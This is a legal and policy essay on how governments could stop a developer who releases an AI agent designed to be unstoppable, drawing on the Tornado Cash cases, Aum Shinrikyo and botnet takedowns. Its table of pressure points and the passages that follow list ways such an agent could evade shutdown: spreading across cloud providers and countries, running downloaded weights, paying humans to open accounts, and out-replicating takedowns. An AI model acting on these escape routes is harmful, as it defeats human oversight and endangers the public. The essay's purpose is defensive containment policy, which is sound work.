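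The programs that run the pools are "smart contracts", which Ethereum's computers store and carry out automatically. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and others launched them in 2019. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the developers could at first change the pools' code. In 2020 they permanently gave up this power over at least twenty contracts through a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. Nobody has been able to alter or remove those contracts since.

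In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued. The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them or exclude anyone else from using them. The judges noted that the sanctions didn't stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

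The decision has limited reach. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many groups running similar networks keep some control over them, and the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to those groups. Even Tornado Cash had parts that its developers could still change and disconnect. After the Treasury announced the sanctions, the project's website went offline, GitHub removed its code, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, froze about $75,000 held at the listed addresses. The pools kept running, but they hide each user among the others, so every honest user who left made the remaining ones easier to trace.

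The lone developer's agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash, which runs on Ethereum. Thousands of computers around the world each hold a copy of Ethereum's contracts and can run them with little computing power, whereas a capable AI model needs expensive chips that somebody owns. Even if a court couldn't treat the agent's code as property, it could still treat the server running it as property.

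### The verdict against Roman Storm

American prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. On 6 August 2025 a jury in New York convicted him of the last charge and could not agree on the other two.

Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, had not laundered any money himself, and both sides accepted that some customers were honest. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) describes how his lawyers compared the software to a hammer, which people can use well or badly, and said that he had tried to block some users. Mayer Brown concludes that the jury did not accept his claim that he couldn't control who used the platform, and suggests that jurors may expect developers to find ways to oversee what they create. This is only an inference, because juries don't give reasons, and the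 same jury couldn't agree on whether he had conspired to launder money.

The prosecutors relied mostly on what Storm did after the ceremony. In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says that he and his partners paid for important infrastructure, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profits, and that he knew the service was moving over $1 billion in criminal money. In April 2025 the Justice Department had told prosecutors not to charge mere licensing violations involving digital assets. Storm's prosecutors kept the charge by arguing that he had knowingly transmitted criminal proceeds, which the same statute also forbids. The charge carries a maximum sentence of five years.

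Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. His lawyers argue that failing to prevent a bad act isn't the same as agreeing to help with it, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a group that advocates for developers. In March 2026 the Supreme Court gave them a better argument by holding in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider wasn't liable for piracy merely for knowing about it. The prosecutors replied that *Cox* was "inapposite" and that Storm had taken no meaningful steps against illegal use, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026).

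At the hearing on 9 April, Judge Failla asked a prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that could be a crime, and she told him, "You were better off before you started talking" (Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*). She also warned both sides not to read much into her questions. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reported that she had several weeks to decide whether to acquit Storm, and that he faced a retrial later in 2026 if she ruled against him.

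If creating unstoppable software is legal but maintaining it may be a crime, a developer faces the least legal risk when he abandons it completely. *Van Loon* creates the same incentive, because the contracts fell outside the sanctions law only once nobody could control them. Applied to AI, these rules would favour a lone developer who discards his keys over one who stays to fix dangerous faults.

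A Dutch court dealt with this problem better in May 2024, when it convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. It treated the lack of control as the developers' own choice, reasoning that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against misuse, he should have built in a way to do so. An AI law could likewise punish the release of a dangerous system without an off switch, whether or not the developer did anything afterwards.

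### What Japan's police missed

Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, taught openly that an apocalyptic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, but only a small number made weapons. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Police had several warnings. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families who opposed the sect, with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge turned up in the family's flat, but the local police treated the case as a disappearance. In June 1994 the sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Investigators focused on Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had called for help when his wife collapsed, because he kept chemicals at home. The next month, people living near an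 Aum compound complained of foul fumes, and tests later found a by-product of sarin in the soil.

The police were slow to act partly because Aum had been a registered religious corporation since 1989. The Japanese state had persecuted religious groups before 1945, and officials didn't want to seem to be doing it again. The sect also sued its critics readily, and police forces in different prefectures were each investigating part of the case. Japan had no law that specifically banned making sarin until April 1995. The police planned to raid the compound on 22 March, but Aum found out and attacked two days earlier.

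Asahara's doctrine alone would have been a poor reason for a raid, because many religious groups expect the end of the world and hurt nobody; the badge, the fumes and the soil were much better reasons. But the doctrine should have led the police to connect these clues sooner, since a group that expects a war has an obvious use for nerve gas. A declaration that nobody will be able to stop an AI agent could likewise help the police interpret a cloud provider's report that somebody's software was breaking into its customers' machines.

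Aum is an imperfect comparison. It had a compound with a chemical plant that neighbours could smell, and it had already killed people. A lone developer working on rented servers would leave fewer signs, and the first serious sign might come after the AI is released.

### Where the authorities can apply pressure

A developer who ignores the law still depends on companies that don't. The table lists the main ones.

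| | What it can do | How a determined developer could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Close the account and wipe the machine | Spread copies across several providers and countries |
| AI company that runs the model for the agent | Refuse the agent's requests | Run downloaded weights instead |
| Website that hosts models and code | Remove the files | Share them directly between users' computers |
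| Issuer of a digital dollar, or a currency exchange | Freeze the agent's money | Use a cryptocurrency that nobody issues |
| Domain name company | Take the project's website offline | Advertise elsewhere, since the agent needs no website |

Cloud providers matter most, because an agent without a computer can't do anything. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Arbel and colleagues make the same comparison with banking when they discuss the general problem of connecting an AI's actions to a person. The lone developer would pass an identity check, but his agent couldn't pass one by itself after he had left. It could try to pay somebody to open an account for it. Qu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, a website where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. The police could then find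 whoever opened the account.

Websites that host models can do less once a file has spread. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Somebody posted them publicly about a week later, and Meta never regained control of them.

Qu and colleagues correctly write that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself, but they leave out the money in it. The issuer of a digital dollar can freeze it in any wallet, as Circle did at the Tornado Cash addresses. An agent that holds only ether avoids this risk, but it may struggle to pay providers that accept only dollars.

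These companies need to shut down copies of an agent faster than it can make new ones, but they don't have to catch every copy. Suppose a copy needs ten days to earn enough money to start another. If providers shut down the average copy after eight days, each copy starts an average of 0.8 new ones, and 100 copies will shrink to about 11 over ten generations. If the average copy lasts twelve days, the 100 copies will grow to about 620.

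Making it harder for an agent to earn money therefore helps as much as finding it sooner. Qu and colleagues suggest adding costs to fully automated work, checking whether customers are human in sensitive places, and watching for software that rents machines in unusual patterns. If these measures doubled the time a copy needed to pay for another, providers would have 20 days to find it instead of 10.

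The arithmetic is less encouraging if one provider is careless, because copies would last longest there and the agent could learn to rent its next machines from the same company. Qu and colleagues think central control "affects prevalence, not existence", meaning that it can make such agents rarer but can't eliminate them. That seems right for small agents but is less clearly true of the most capable models, because relatively few companies rent out the chips to run them at scale.

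*NRA v. Vullo* limits how officials may pressure companies such as cloud providers. Officials can tell a provider that a particular machine is attacking hospitals, but they can't threaten the provider over a customer's opinions.

### After the developer has let go

Arresting a lone developer is worthwhile even if the arrest alone doesn't stop his agent. Suppose the agent has been running for a month and he has deleted his keys, so he can't obey an order to stop it. Investigators can still question him about how the agent chooses its providers, what its network traffic looks like and which wallets it started with, and a prosecutor can offer him a lighter sentence for answering.

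The FBI has experience cleaning up hacked computers, which it could draw on if the agent has spread to them. Qakbot was malicious software that had infected about 700,000 computers. In August 2023 the FBI took over part of the network that controlled it and sent the infected machines a program that removed it. Since 2016 a single federal judge has been able to approve searches of hacked computers in many districts at once.

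But Qakbot depended on central servers, and an agent whose copies could each act alone would offer no similar target. Qakbot's operators were also still free, and Microsoft had seen a new version in circulation by that December. An agent that could modify itself might come back faster.

The government can also target an agent's money through civil forfeiture, in which it sues the property itself and so doesn't need to show who owns the agent. Qu and colleagues suggest going further and giving such agents a limited legal identity, so that a court could fine one, freeze its funds or require it to carry insurance. They would also keep the people who enabled or profited from the agent liable, so that a developer couldn't use it to avoid responsibility. An agent built to escape control is unlikely to appear in court, but a judge could still order an exchange to freeze its account.

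### Developers in other countries

Enforcement can depend heavily on where someone lives, as the cases against the three founders of Tornado Cash show. Storm stood trial in New York and Pertsev in the Netherlands. American prosecutors also charged Semenov, but Mayer Brown's August 2025 account lists him as wanted.

Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries. In May 2000, the Love Bug computer worm spread from the Philippines to millions of computers worldwide within days. Investigators identified a suspect in Manila, Onel de Guzman, but the Philippines had no law against what he had done. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the United States couldn't extradite him. The Philippines passed a suitable law within weeks, but it didn't apply to earlier acts.

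If only one state outlawed uncontrollable AI, it would have the same difficulty. It could more easily get help against an agent that broke into computers, since most countries now punish that. Some countries, including Russia, also refuse to extradite their own citizens for any crime.

A developer who relies on distance or anonymity may still be identified and prosecuted. Roman Sterlingov, a Russian-Swedish citizen, ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog for about ten years before American agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport in 2021. Investigators had traced old cryptocurrency payments for the site's domain name to him. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld his conviction. It found the forensic evidence reliable enough and accepted that prosecutors could try him in Washington, D.C., according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. If the software were an agent that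 copies itself, an arrest after ten years would probably come too late to contain it.

### How many harmless people would the police flag?

Very few people who talk about AI replacing humanity are dangerous, so even a fairly accurate screen will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 20,000 Americans have publicly said they want AI beyond human control, and ten of them have the will and the ability to release something dangerous. Analysts who read all 20,000 people's writing correctly flag eight of the ten and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else, which is about 1,000 people.

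| | Dangerous people | Harmless people | Harmless for each dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made such a statement | 10 | 19,990 | 1,999 |
| Flagged from statements alone | 8 | about 1,000 | 125 |
| Still flagged after a check on conduct | 6 | about 20 | 3 |

The last row adds a check for signs of actual work, such as published code, rented chips or complaints of hacking. If six of the eight dangerous people among the 1,008 show such signs, along with 2% of the harmless ones, the police have only 26 people to look at, but they miss four of the ten dangerous people overall.

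These figures are invented, and the first row matters most. If only one of the 20,000 people were dangerous, the screen based on statements would flag about 1,250 harmless people for each dangerous one it caught. The check on conduct might also work less well than the table suggests, because many harmless enthusiasts write code for autonomous agents. The table also omits dangerous people who say nothing.

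The harm a false alarm does depends on what the police do next. If an analyst spends an hour reading the public posts of each of 1,000 flagged people, the work takes about 25 working weeks, and most of those people never notice. If agents search all 1,000 homes, they treat many people the way the government treated Steve Kurtz, the artist whose petri dishes led to a four-year prosecution.

### The case for acting early and lightly

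An official worried about a lone developer could begin by writing to ask what the developer's AI agent can do, who holds its keys, and how the developer would stop it if it started stealing. Sending the letter takes little effort. Many developers would have good answers, and some would realise that they had none and add a spending limit.

If the answers were bad, the official could send a formal warning. The warning could later help a prosecutor prove recklessness, because a developer who has read that his agent is breaking into other people's accounts can't easily claim he was unaware of it.

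Investigators should monitor a developer's private messages or search his servers only as a last resort. An American judge can issue a search warrant only if there is probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. At present, that would have to be a crime such as computer intrusion. A new offence of releasing a dangerous agent without an off switch would let investigators get warrants earlier, which is one of the stronger practical arguments for creating it.

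Some evidence suggests that light measures work on young programmers. From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for cyberattack-for-hire websites that using such sites was illegal. Ben Collier and his colleagues at Cambridge found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. But those customers were mostly teenagers who hadn't thought much about the law, and a warning letter would probably be less effective against someone who has written a manifesto arguing that the law shouldn't matter.

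Japan chose to monitor Aum after the subway attack. In 1997 a government commission refused to dissolve the sect under an old law against subversion. In 1999 parliament passed a law that requires groups that have committed mass murder to report their members and assets and admit inspectors. Officials must justify the surveillance again every three years. This is a fairly restrained response to a sect that had gassed a subway. The renewal requirement would also suit a law on AI developers, though the Japanese law applies only to groups that have already killed.

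One of critics' main worries about early intervention is selective enforcement. They fear that officials who can send letters to anybody will tend to send them to foreigners, eccentrics and people who annoy the government. Executives whose far more capable models might escape would be left alone because they have lawyers and contacts in government. American courts rarely help in such cases. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who claims that prosecutors singled him out because of his race must show that they did not prosecute people of other races in similar circumstances, which is hard to do without seeing the prosecutors' files.

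The safeguards therefore have to come earlier. The FBI's rules already forbid agents to investigate people solely because of what they say, and an AI agency could adopt a stricter version. The agency would write only to people who had published code, rented computers or taken some other step, and never to those who had only advocated building uncontrollable AI. It would also publish how many letters it sent each year and how many led to anything, so that outsiders could work out the rate of false alarms.

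The other worry is the effect on open-source developers, who give their work away and can't afford lawyers. Storm had raised $4.7 million for his defence by the time of the verdict, and the Ethereum Foundation had promised $500,000 towards his appeal. Almost no programmer could expect that kind of support. Someone who maintains a popular agent for free might abandon the project after receiving an official letter, leaving its users with software that nobody was fixing.

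A clear rule would reassure most of them. For example, the law could protect anyone who publishes an agent that stops by itself unless a person renews it every 30 days. A programmer could add this feature in an afternoon, and honest users would barely notice it. The lone developer could remove it just as easily, but that would be a specific step to make his agent harder to stop, which is much better evidence against him than a manifesto.
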